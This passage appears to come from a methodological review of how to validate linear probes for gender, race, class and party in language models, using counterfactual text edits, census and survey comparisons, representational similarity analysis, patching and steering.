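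Klein's other remedy is a "nuisance-erased" probe. Before fitting the weights, Klein calculates the difference between the average activations for male and female surgeons, does the same for nurses, and removes both difference directions from the activations. In Qwen, this lowered the shift from 0.22 to 0.07 with no meaningful loss of accuracy, even at the 90 per cent setting. The method requires gender labels for the training texts, and it can remove only the correlates that a researcher has labelled.

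The acceptance rate overstates the quality of the edits. One of the judges was the same model that wrote them. When Klein changed one gendered word back, leaving a biography with mixed cues, both judges still accepted 18 per cent of the results. Checked against human labels, 94 per cent of the accepted restaurant review edits were correct, but the judges had rejected half of the good ones. Klein also notes that the probes were applied to only two models of moderate size, that each experiment tested only one named correlate, and that the results show what in a text affects a probe's score, not how the model uses the information. Klein regards passing such a test as necessary evidence for validity, but not proof of it.

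Here too, gender was the correlate and occupation was the target. To test a gender probe, a researcher would reverse the edit, changing "nurse" to "surgeon" and leaving the pronouns unchanged.

### Why a probe picks up correlates it does not need

One might expect a gender probe to ignore occupation whenever gender alone is enough to get every label right. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it may not. Four invented biographies illustrate the proof. Each activation has one value for gender and one for profession:

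| Biography | Gender value | Profession value |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Woman, surgeon | 3 | −1 |
| Man, nurse | −3 | 1 |
| Man, surgeon | −1 | −1 |

A probe that uses only the gender value labels all four biographies correctly, and the closest ones lie at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both values equally also labels all four correctly, but every biography lies 1.41 from its boundary. Logistic regression without a penalty, if run long enough, converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the second probe's. Changing the female nurse to a surgeon then moves her score by half the gap between women and men, which puts her exactly on the boundary.

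Half the women and half the men in this example are nurses, so the sample is already balanced. The probe still uses profession because profession matches gender in the two biographies that mark gender only weakly. Researchers who balance a training set might therefore also check the balance among the texts closest to the probe's decision boundary.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial sentences and varied how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and a scientific topic, occurred together. The probes recovered the properties consistently up to a correlation of about 0.5 and got worse beyond it. Klein's 70 per cent setting corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 and the 90 per cent setting to 0.8. At 70 per cent, gender edits moved the scores of the most accurate Qwen probes by only 0.01 to 0.14. The natural rates in the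 biographies correspond to a correlation of about 0.76, so a probe trained on surgeons and nurses sampled at those rates is likely to confuse gender with occupation.

### Probes trained without any example of the concept

A probe may score well above chance by learning only a correlate of its category. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on 148 kinds of object with ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. For "horse", for example, they trained a standard probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second probe to separate 50 horseless photographs that the first had wrongly labelled "horse" from other horseless photographs. On test photographs, the standard probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the second kind 74 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

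The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur in the same rooms. Images that strongly activated the standard "car" probe contained roads and vegetation as well as cars. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from such surroundings. However, some of the overlap comes from the appearance of the objects themselves. A photograph that a probe mistakes for a horse may show a cow, which, like a horse, has four legs and can have a brown coat.

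These were images, and 100 training examples are few for a network with so many activation values, so the figures may not carry over to text. The procedure would still carry over. A researcher could collect men's letters that a gender probe labels "woman", train a second probe to separate them from other men's letters, and test the second probe on letters by women. If the second probe did nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that it detects gender.

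### Single changes to a user's message

A replication of Chen and colleagues' user probes used text edits to study gender. The researcher wrote 48 neutral messages to an assistant, on subjects such as cooking and travel, and made 520 pairs by changing one feature of a message at a time. The edits included adding an emoji or slang, making the grammar more complex, and stating something about the user. Random edits served as a baseline. The main model was Llama-3.2-3B.

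Adding emoji changed the gender probe's output more than any other kind of edit, with a standardised effect of 23.4, compared with 14.2 for explicit self-disclosure. A single emoji changed the predicted gender in 15 per cent of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Placing the emoji in the middle of a message instead of at the end preserved 89 per cent of the effect, so the effect was not mainly due to the emoji being close to the token where the probe was applied. Expanding contractions and switching to British spelling had almost no effect, which makes them useful as placebo edits.

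A plain statement of gender moved the probe more than an emoji did, even though emoji ranked above disclosure. The probe gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of "male", which is 2.75 on its raw scale. Emoji moved the raw score by 0.62 on average, and a shift of that size towards "female" would lower the probability only to 0.89. Adding "as a mum of three" moved the raw score by 2.75 and lowered the probability to about 0.5. Disclosure probably ranked lower because the category also covered statements about things other than gender, such as a career or an expensive hotel. "As a dad of three" moved the raw score about as far in the other direction, but the probability rose only to 0.996 because it was already high. Edits towards the group the probe already favours will therefore seem weak unless researchers report raw scores.

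The researcher retrained the probes on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B and repeated all the edits. The effects followed a similar pattern to those in the first model, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, although emoji had less than half the effect on gender in two of the three. All four models may associate emoji with women. Klein's results suggest another explanation, that the conversations used to train the probes contained more emoji when the user was playing a woman. Probes trained on those conversations would then learn the same association from any model. Garg found that a classifier given only the users' turns did as well as one given the full conversations, so the training cues are in what the role-played users wrote. Counting the emoji in those turns would be an easy first check, and retraining the probes on conversations with equal numbers of emoji would be a better one.

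### Edits for a race probe

Replacing "Russian" with "Polish" in the clinical notes could have tested the "White" direction that points to Russia in the same way. A fuller test of a race probe is harder, because edits that change a person's race often change the meaning of a text too. Klein had this problem when replacing Muslims and LGBTQ people with Christians and straight people in online comments. Both judges accepted only 13 per cent of the edits. Swapping the group in "the baker discriminated against the gay couple", for instance, changes the accusation. The accepted edits still revealed a serious fault in the most accurate toxicity probes. Toxic comments in their training data usually mentioned one of the original groups, and the probes tended to rank harmless comments about those groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

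It is easier to leave a stated race alone and edit its correlates. Take a probe trained to separate job letters by Black and White applicants, and test letters in which the applicant's race is stated outright. A researcher could make four edits to the letters that say the applicant is Black:

| Correlate | Edit | What else the edit may change | Placebo edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Jamal" to "Greg" | Apparent social class | "Jamal" to "Tyrone" |
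| Dialect | African American English to standard English | Formality and reading difficulty | Casual to formal standard English |
| College | Howard, a historically Black university, to Harvard | Prestige and city | A less selective to a more selective college, neither historically Black |
| Place | A mostly Black neighbourhood to a mostly White one | Apparent income | A poorer to a richer neighbourhood with the same racial make-up |

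These placebos are stricter controls than Klein's synonyms because each copies a side effect of the real edit. If changing "Howard" to "Harvard" moves the score by 0.3 of the class gap and the college placebo moves it by 0.25 of the gap, the probe mostly responds to prestige.

Deleting a cue would also shorten the text, so *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces it with a neutral filler. Each user turn in the paper's five-turn dialogues contains one cue to race, gender or age, such as a food or a hobby. The assistant's turns stay the same in every version, and the order of the cues varies at random.

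None of the four edits can stand in for the others, judging by how models respond to such cues. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled a user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement, in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They measured how each cue changed the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. Different lists of names had nearly identical effects (correlations of about 0.99), but the effects of dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with those of the other cues for the same race. The answers for Black and White users under the same cue were more alike (0.98) than the answers for one race under different kinds of cue (0.66).

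Conclusions about bias also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced racial differences in opposite directions. A researcher therefore learns much more from adding a second kind of cue than from adding a second list of names.

Dialect is the hardest cue to interpret. When Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo2 to infer the user's race, it never answered "Black" for prompts in African American English. Yet dialect changed OLMo2's advice more than it changed the advice of either other model. OLMo2 must have been responding to something about the wording that its stated guess about race did not reflect. A race probe's score could change for the same reason, so the placebo matters most here. It is also hardest to design here because, as Tonneau and colleagues point out, a dialect associated with White speakers would bring in differences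 of region or class.

The cues also interact. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, notes that an experiment with names on CVs would fail if employers could still infer race from the applicant's college or neighbourhood. Similarly, changing a name to "Greg" may hardly change a probe's score in a letter that mentions Howard University, even if the probe responds strongly to names in other texts. Researchers should therefore test each edit both with the other cues present and with those cues replaced by neutral fillers.

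### Which correlates to hold fixed

So far the test assumes that a name, a dialect, a college and a neighbourhood are distinct from race. Some philosophers disagree, and their accounts lead to different edits. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* separates "thin" accounts, on which race consists only of appearance and ancestry, from "thick" accounts, which also include social facts. Among the thick accounts, Paul Taylor's includes social position, such as employment and housing, Charles Mills's includes culture and experience, and Ian Haney López's includes the choices people make in daily life.

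The table applies these accounts to the job letters. The shifts are invented, and each represents the effect of making all the edits in the third column at once.

| What makes up race | Edits that change race | Edits that change only correlates | Shift from correlates, as a share of the class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance and ancestry | Stated race | Name, dialect, college, place | 0.60 |
| These and social position, including housing | Stated race, place | Name, dialect, college | 0.55 |
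| These, culture and everyday choices | Stated race and all four cues | None of the four | Not applicable |

On the first account, the probe has a serious fault, because more than half the class gap can come from things other than race. On the third, a valid score should move in this way, and a probe that ignored all four cues would be faulty. Someone who thinks races are genetic populations would use the first row, as a thin constructionist would, although the two disagree about what race is.

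Weinberger would also treat the four cues as signals of race rather than parts of it, without denying that race is socially constructed. He compares race to a painting's authenticity, which affects the price only because of how people value art but is still distinct from the evidence for it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* objects that treating every cue as a signal leaves little in race except appearance and ancestry, which makes it a thin account of race.

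The accounts also disagree about how far a score should move when race itself changes. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) distinguishes a *ceteris paribus* change, which alters only the protected attribute, from a *mutatis mutandis* change, which also alters whatever depends on it. It prefers the second for socially constructed categories. In the letters, a *ceteris paribus* change replaces "Black" with "White" but keeps Jamal's name, his college, Howard, and his neighbourhood. A *mutatis mutandis* change replaces those details too.

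It is also unclear whether gender can be separated from its correlates, even occupation. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) objects to causal diagrams in which sex affects a student's choice of department, because they assume that "sex" would keep its present meaning if that pattern disappeared. Weinberger describes a play based on a 2016 presidential debate in which actors of the opposite gender copied Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than they had disliked the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. The same smile meant something different on a man. Similarly, swapping the pronouns in a text while keeping its style could change how that style affects a gender probe.

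### Reporting results under several accounts

A researcher can run one set of edits and let readers apply their own account. With two values for each of the four cues, every letter has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, and stating the applicant's race as either Black or White makes 32. Every row of the table above can be computed from the scores for these 32 versions. A researcher can also use them to check whether the effects of the cues add up. If the name, dialect and college edits separately moved the score by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, their sum would be 0.65, but the joint shift in the table is 0.55, so publishing only the separate shifts would overstate the fault under Taylor's account.

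The report should give the shift for each edit next to the shift for its placebo. It should then give the joint shift under each account and list the cues that the account treats as part of race. Tonneau and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues instead of one pooled figure. The weights in a pooled figure would depend on the choice of account, and readers would not see that choice.

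No probe can pass under every account, because the first requires the score to stay the same when Jamal's letter changes from Howard to Harvard, and the third requires it to change. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) mentions methods for making a decision approximately fair under several competing causal models at once, but these work only when the models' requirements are compatible. The researcher therefore has to say which claim the score supports. For example, readers with any view of race can check the claim "This score follows stated race and changes little with name, dialect, college or place."

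Some of the 32 versions will describe very few real people. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* argues that changing only the name on a CV can turn a typical White applicant into a highly unusual Black one, or into someone who does not exist. A probe's scores may also be erratic on unusual combinations, because its training data may have contained nothing like them. The researcher could count how often each combination occurs in real letters and report the rare ones separately. Leaving them out would restore the correlation that the edits were meant to break.

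## Comparisons with census, labour and survey data

A gender probe can pass every editing test and still give accountants a score that differs widely from labour statistics. To test whether a direction is faithful, researchers apply the probe to names, jobs or groups that were not in its training texts and compare the scores with data that others collected for another purpose. Agreement also rules out the possibility that the probe is accurate only because it detects phrases such as "I'm a woman", since such a probe would give plumbers and nannies the same score.

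### From stated attributes to names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, made such comparisons for four open models: Magistral 24B (French), Qwen3 14B (Chinese), and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B (both American). They wrote 2,500 prompts in which a user states a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor). Many prompts also mention someone else, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes must distinguish the user from other people. Every combination of the three attributes occurred equally often, so detecting race or class could not help a probe predict gender. Chen and colleagues had no such safeguard, because their role-played users could talk about whatever a language model associates with men or women.

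The probes read the last token's activation. In cross-validation, their average AUC was at least 0.99 in the three larger models and 0.921 in OLMo. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then ran them on sentences in which users gave only a name, using 50 first names for each sex and 50 surnames for each race from US census records. In Magistral, the gender probe separated men's first names from women's with an AUC of 0.989, and the race probe separated the two lists of surnames with an AUC of 0.984. Results were similar in the other models.

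First names are an easy test, however, because most belong to one sex at least 95 per cent of the time, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026). Harley, Emerson and Quinn would be harder. The bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists them as names that men and women share about equally. A faithful direction should put Quinn near the middle, but an AUC for clearly male and clearly female names doesn't test this. For race, one could check whether the surname Jefferson, about three-quarters of whose bearers are Black, scores between Washington and Krueger.

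Bouchaud and Ramaciotti made this kind of graded comparison for occupations. They took 50 jobs from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, wrote 25 sentences for each in which a user mentions the job, and compared each job's average scores with its share of women and its hourly wage. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Model | Gender score and share of women | Class score and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
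| Qwen | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The gender correlations are high, given that the probes were never trained on occupations. The wage correlations are less certain. With 50 occupations, a true correlation anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.6 could plausibly produce Qwen's 0.396. A low correlation also doesn't necessarily mean the probe is inaccurate, because outside data may define a category differently from the probe's training data. The class probe was trained on users who called themselves rich or poor, and wages measure only part of that, as Jacobs and Wallach's example of a wealthy artist with few sales shows.

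A rank correlation also does not detect exaggeration. Suppose women hold 88, 50 and 10 per cent of the jobs in three occupations and a model treats them as 99, 60 and 1 per cent female. The correlation is 1 because the order is right, but the model overstates the difference between the first and last occupations.

The correlations also don't settle whether the probe measures something about the user. The old word embeddings, which had no users, also placed occupations along a line from "he" to "she". If the word "nanny" has a female association wherever it occurs, the probe might give similar scores to a user who works as a nanny and one who writes "My neighbour is a nanny". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked that the probes could distinguish users from other people when a prompt stated someone's gender, race or class, but they don't report the same check for jobs. Another useful test would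 be to score a user who writes "I'm a man and I work as a nanny". If that user scored much closer to "female" than a man who works as a plumber, the gender score would partly measure occupation, like the invalid scores in Klein's experiments.

### What a survey of stereotypes adds

Labour statistics cover jobs, but there are no official figures on which race people associate with a minivan. For such items, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a survey from *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), a study of word embeddings. In the survey, 398 people in the United States, recruited on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, rated 59 items on scales from 0 to 100. For example, they rated how feminine or masculine a steak is, and how "White" or "African American" it is. The items were vehicles, music, sports, foods, clothes, first names and occupations.

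For each pair of items whose ratings clearly differed, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked whether the probe put the two in the same order as the respondents had. Guessing would be right half the time. Averaging the seven kinds of item equally gives these results:

| Model | Gender (per cent) | Race (per cent) | Class (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | 84 | 77 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS | 81 | 80 | 70 |
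| Qwen | 89 | 72 | 73 |
| OLMo | 86 | 71 | 68 |

Accuracy varied widely around the averages. The race probes ordered 86 to 100 per cent of the pairs of first names correctly, but only 58 per cent of the pairs of occupations in Magistral and Qwen. In GPT-OSS, the class probe was barely better than chance for clothes (51 per cent) and music (53 per cent). Some of these figures are based on few pairs, and the wording of the prompts may have affected others. For example, the class probe was trained on sentences in which people call themselves rich, so it may have responded to the word "rich" in a prompt about steak's "rich, beefy flavor".

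This survey measures what people associate with a word, whereas wage data measure a fact about jobs, so agreeing with the survey is different from agreeing with wages. When a respondent rates steak as masculine, no fact about steak makes the rating right or wrong. Ratings of occupations can be compared with facts, but they too record associations. *The Geometry of Culture* accepts this and argues that word embeddings contain bias because they accurately reflect a biased culture. By that standard, a probe that puts "doctor" on the White side accurately reflects American stereotypes, whatever proportion of doctors are Black.

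### Whether models follow the population or the text

Models learn from text, so a match with labour statistics must come from what people write. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check this for OLMo because its developers published its training data. They took a random sample of ten billion tokens and collected passages that mention the sports and occupations in their study. GPT-5 then labelled the gender of up to a thousand people per item, and it agreed closely with a human annotator on 250 passages. The share of women in these passages correlated with OLMo's gender scores at 0.795 for occupations and 0.776 for sports. One would expect this if the model had learned its associations from how often men and women appear in each role, though a correlation can't prove it.

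Most nurses are women, and text about nurses is mostly about women, so a model that associates nursing with women could be following either the text or the workforce. Only a case where the two disagree can show which. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports such a case in the association of women with youth. US census data from the past decade show no correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the median age of its workers. Among registered nurses, women are slightly older than men on average, at 43.2 against 41.9, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*. Yet in GPT-2 Large, social roles positioned as more male were also positioned as older, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles such as "intern" and "chairman of the board". Eight other language models showed the same pattern.

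These models had apparently learned a distortion that is common in published material. Guilbeault and colleagues also report that GPT-2's associations helped predict real age distributions by gender and occupation, so the distortion was only partial. A direction can agree with the census on one subject and contradict it on another, so Qwen's 0.866 for the share of women in jobs is no reason to trust its gender direction on age, income or any other subject where nobody has compared it with data.

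### A race direction that changes a country

To test whether the models use the directions, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered them. They asked each model to guess whether the user's parents were from France or Nigeria, and took 100 answers at each steering strength. As they pushed the activations further along the race direction, the answers moved from one country to the other. Steering along the gender direction similarly changed guesses about whether the user was called Luna or Max, and the class direction changed guesses between the South Bronx and Manhattan. (Outside the steering tests, they found that GPT-5's career advice varied with the sports a user played, but nobody outside OpenAI can probe GPT-5.)

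The race probe's training labels were "Black" and "White" and did not include countries. Its direction could still change the answer in at least two ways. Steering might make the model treat the user as Black and therefore infer that Nigeria is more likely than France. Most Nigerians are Black and most French people are not, so even a perfectly valid race direction would then have this effect. Or the direction might contain information about Africa, because texts about Black people and texts about African countries share many words. It would then be partly a nationality direction.

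The question about France and Nigeria can't separate these explanations, because the two countries differ in both respects. A choice between Haiti and Nigeria would be more informative, because both populations are mostly Black. A direction that encodes only race should have little effect on the answer, whereas one that contains information about Africa should favour Nigeria. A choice between the United States and Nigeria would test the quality of the model's inference. Most Black Americans have American parents, so a shift to "Nigeria" would be a poor inference.

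Nationality can be studied separately from race. A linear classifier in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) predicted which of 22 countries a statement about culture came from, with a macro-F1 of 53 per cent where chance is 4.5 per cent. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026) built directions from English texts about Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Adding them made a Gemma model attribute more content to those countries than adding random directions did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report no comparison with random directions. A researcher with race and nationality directions for the same model could remove the part of the race direction that lies along the Nigeria direction and test whether the remainder still changes the model's answer.

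Hu and colleagues found a similar mixture in clinical notes, where the "Black" direction they trained on indirect mentions pointed to Haiti, the Caribbean and Nigeria. All such associations suggest the wrong country for a Black user whose parents were born in Lyon. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that their example is stereotypical and say they chose it to make the effect easy to see. The example shows that the direction can change an output, but not that race, as distinct from nationality, caused the change.

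### What group statistics say about one user

Even a direction that matched the labour statistics exactly would contain no information about a particular nurse beyond their occupation. According to Data USA, 87.8 per cent of America's 3.5 million registered nurses were women in 2024. A probe that classifies the writer of "I'm a nurse" as a woman gives the likelier answer, but that answer would be wrong for about 430,000 male nurses.

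Names have the same problem, and the errors are more common for some groups than for others. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* compares the gender and race reported by 19,924 authors of social science articles with what software guessed from their names. According to the research team's summary, *What's in a Name?*, the software got the gender of Chinese women wrong 43 per cent of the time and the race of Black people from highly educated families wrong 80 per cent of the time. Even a probe whose scores correlate highly with census name data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

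Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's comparisons therefore support the claim that, in these four models, mentioning a name, a job or a hobby moves the activations along directions that also register a stated gender, race or class, often in the order that American statistics or stereotypes would suggest. All their prompts were synthetic, so they could not check the probes against real users' gender.

### Comparing two sets of distances

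A score along one direction can show only whether groups are in the right order. Americans' opinions differ by religion, age and other traits, and a model might capture the differences between religious groups but get those between age groups wrong. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, independent researcher Fathin Difa Robbani compared the whole arrangement of groups inside a model with how those groups answer surveys.

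Jahanparast, Hong and Chang had already found, in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, that activations contain information about group opinions. They trained probes to predict the answers of 22 demographic groups, and the predictions matched the real answers 52 to 66 per cent better than the models' own outputs did. That comparison treats each group separately. Robbani likens it to a phone book with accurate entries and asks whether the entries are also arranged like a map.

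The method is representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) credits it to Kriegeskorte and colleagues in 2008. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of items in one system, does the same in another system, and correlates the two lists of distances. The systems can use different units because the correlation uses only the distances within each.

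An invented example with three groups shows the steps. A survey asks whether the government should regulate business more, the same amount or less.

| Group | More (per cent) | Same (per cent) | Less (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Democrats | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Older Democrats | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Older Republicans | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Robbani measures how far apart two groups' answers are with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps along the answer scale that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. To turn the young Democrats' answers into the older Republicans', 40 per cent of people would have to move two steps, from "more" to "less", so the distance is 0.8. On the model's side, the distance between two groups is one minus the cosine between their activations. Suppose two locations in a model give these results:

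| Pair | Survey | Location A | Location B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and older Democrats | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Young Democrats and older Republicans | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Older Democrats and older Republicans | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At location A, the three distances are in the same order as in the survey, so the rank correlation is 1. At location B, the two older groups are closest together, although their opinions are far apart, and the correlation drops to 0.5. A probe could tell all three groups apart at either location, even though the distances at B don't match the survey's order.

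The method compares only the distances between groups. The correlation would still be 1 if a model attributed Republican opinions to Democrats and Democratic opinions to Republicans, with every answer scale reversed, because all the distances would stay the same.

### How faithful the arrangement was

The real comparison used 169 groups of people who share two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Their answers came from 15 rounds of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, and Robbani averaged the distance between two groups over up to 300 questions. Robbani gave the main model, Mistral-7B, short prompts that stated a group's two attributes in four wordings, and recorded the final token's activations at 1,089 locations: 33 points in the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP outputs.

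The table gives the correlations for the best attention head, which Robbani chose using part of the data and scored on the rest. The range for Mistral comes from two ways of splitting the data. The next column comes from a slightly stricter procedure and is the better one to compare with Qwen3-8B, a model from a second family.

| Groups defined by | Mistral, range | Mistral, stricter | Qwen3-8B |
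|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Individual heads usually matched the survey better than the residual stream did. For religion and party, the stricter procedure gave 0.44 for the best head and 0.17 for the best point in the stream. A pattern that only a few heads carry can be hard to detect in the stream's running sum. Head 16 in layer 11 correlated significantly with the survey for all six types of group.

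The prompts differ only in the words that name the groups, and similar words might produce similar activations whether or not the model has learned anything about opinions. Robbani measured the similarity of these words with a small text encoder. For education and income, this word similarity alone correlated with the survey distances at 0.64, probably because the labels run from low to high. Controlling for it lowered head 16's correlation with the survey distances from 0.67 to 0.35. For the three types that involve party, head 16's correlation stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 after the same control.

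Race with religion was the weakest type in all these tests. The correlation at its best head was 0.45 under one wording of the prompt and 0.16 under another. Only 5 per cent of its heads had a correlation above 0.3, compared with at least 84 per cent in the two strongest types. After the control for similar words, the result for head 16 was not quite significant (p = 0.056). In Qwen3-8B, the best head's correlation of 0.29 could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Noise in the survey can't explain the weak correlations, because simulated repeat surveys with the same numbers of respondents gave almost identical distances.

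Every group in the study combines two attributes, and the correlation doesn't show which of them produced it. This matters more for race than the table suggests. Democrats and Republicans disagree about so much that a head with information only about party might do well on "race and party". The same goes for race and ideology. Race and religion is the only type that includes race without a political label, and it has the weakest evidence of a faithful arrangement. Comparing only groups of the same party, such as Black, White and Asian Democrats, would be a fairer test of race. None of the six types includes gender or nationality.

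The main pattern in Mistral also appeared in Qwen3-8B and in two models that other researchers had trained further from it to simulate people. In all three, heads again did better than the residual stream, and five of the six types passed the test for chance, with race with religion the exception each time. A single head again did well across most types, though a different one, in layer 33. The extra training, part of which used ten billion tokens of data on human behaviour, hardly changed the correlations.

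### Whether the model's answers depend on the arrangement

Robbani tested how much a stated identity affects Mistral by giving it survey questions to answer on behalf of each group and recording the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt, for example a young Democrat with an older Republican, brought the model's answers closer to the new group's real ones by about 0.004 on average, which is under 2 per cent of its total error of about 0.37. In one example, people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points in the survey, but the model's answer changed by only 1.7 points.

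This calculation counts only movement towards the new group's real answers, so it leaves out changes in other directions. A second measurement with different questions gave 3.2 per cent, and 3.9 per cent for a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. That version's small changes were more often in the right direction, but its total error was almost twice as large. Robbani did not repeat the identity swap on Qwen3-8B.

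Other models can react far more strongly to identity. In the US General Social Survey, political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles. In the simulated respondents of *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), they explained 60 to 69 per cent. *Population Fidelity* (2026), by contrast, describes simulated groups whose answers span a narrower range than those of real groups. The findings may differ partly because of how researchers read the answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that the probabilities a model gives to possible answers and the percentages it states when asked about a group measure different things. Robbani used only the probabilities of answer letters and limits the conclusion to them.

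Patching tests the more specific claim that the information at a particular place affects the answer. Robbani took 12 pairs of groups of each type and 20 questions on which each pair disagreed strongly. While Mistral answered for one group, Robbani replaced its activations at the token that states the identity with those from the other group. Replacing the output of head 16 alone never reliably moved the answers towards the other group's real ones. For race and religion, it moved them away on average, and in all 12 pairs it did worse than replacing a randomly chosen head. A scrambled version of the same numbers changed the output twice as much but in no consistent direction, so damage to the activations alone does not explain why the answers moved away.

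Replacing all 32 heads in layer 11 was more effective. The clearest result was for race and ideology, where the patch produced 42 per cent of the effect of changing the whole identity (p = 0.002). For age and party, it produced 41 per cent, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The other four types showed no clear effect at this layer, and a search through all 32 layers found no other effect distinguishable from chance.

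Robbani concludes that a map's faithfulness does not indicate whether the model uses it, because the only clear effect was in a type with a fairly weak map, while education and income had one of the best maps and no detectable effect. This seems right as a warning against inferring use from faithfulness, but it is less secure as a finding about Mistral. Twelve pairs per type are few, and Mistral hardly changes its answers even when the whole identity changes, so a patch could reveal little. Patching one layer would also miss any copies of the information in other layers. The effect for race and ideology may be due entirely to ideology, since the patch replaced both.

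The correlations in the table come from prompts that only state an identity, while the patching experiments used prompts that also ask a question. When Robbani measured the arrangement in the second kind of prompt, the correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Mistral may have made no use of the arrangement of those groups because little of it was left by the time the model answered. This explanation does not cover every type, since the correlation was still 0.39 for age and party and rose from 0.33 to 0.49 for race with religion. Robbani ran the patching experiments only on Mistral, and nobody yet knows whether Qwen3-8B would give the same results.

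### A baseline that ignores the group

In the last experiment, Robbani tested how well a probe could predict a group's survey answers from Mistral's activations. Each probe was trained on all but one group of the same type and tested on the group left out. The probes' predictions were 21 to 31 per cent closer to the survey than the model's own answers, which agrees with Jahanparast and colleagues' earlier finding.

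A much simpler method did better. For each question, it predicted the left-out group's answer by averaging the other groups' real answers, using no information about the left-out group itself. The table shows the average distance from the real answers for groups defined by age and party.

| Prediction | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|
| Mistral's own answers | 0.300 |
| Best probe | 0.211 |
| Average of the other groups | 0.133 |

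The average beat every probe in all six types. This is possible because answers differ more between questions than between groups. If about 80 per cent of every group thinks drug prices are too high, predicting 80 per cent for everyone gives a small error. A probe can therefore improve on the model's answers by learning how people in general respond to the question. The comparison is fair to the probes because their training data included the other groups' answers to the same questions.

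Robbani also tested whether the probes could put the groups in order on a single question, for example from most to least in favour of a policy. The average rank correlation between the predicted and the real order was between −0.05 and 0.07 for the probes and between 0.06 and 0.11 for Mistral's own answers. Given the number of respondents, a perfect prediction would have reached at least 0.81. The arrangement of groups that matches the survey over hundreds of questions is therefore almost no help in predicting their order on any one question.

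## Steering along a category direction and its side effects

Steering can show whether information about party or race affects what a model writes, which a probe score can't. If pushing the activations along a direction changes the model's answer to the same prompt, something along that direction affects the output.

When steering along a direction changes a model's output, the experiment doesn't show which property represented along that direction caused the change. Suppose Democratic politicians mostly represent cities, and a "party" direction of length 1 has a component of 0.8 along party and 0.6 along city life. A push of 5 then moves the activations by 4 along party and by 3 along city life. If the model now recommends moving to a big city, either shift could be responsible. Even a strong effect doesn't show which one was, because, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model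 Computes From?* (2026) notes, interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not identify a unique internal representation.

### Pushing Llama along a party direction

Tam also steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 with her party probe, trained on congressional tweets from 2016 to 2023. She used the probe's weights at layer 18 as the steering direction. Scoring the tweets with these weights gave an AUC of 0.945, far higher than the difference of class means gave. Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that the difference of means could still have been better for steering, even though it was less accurate.

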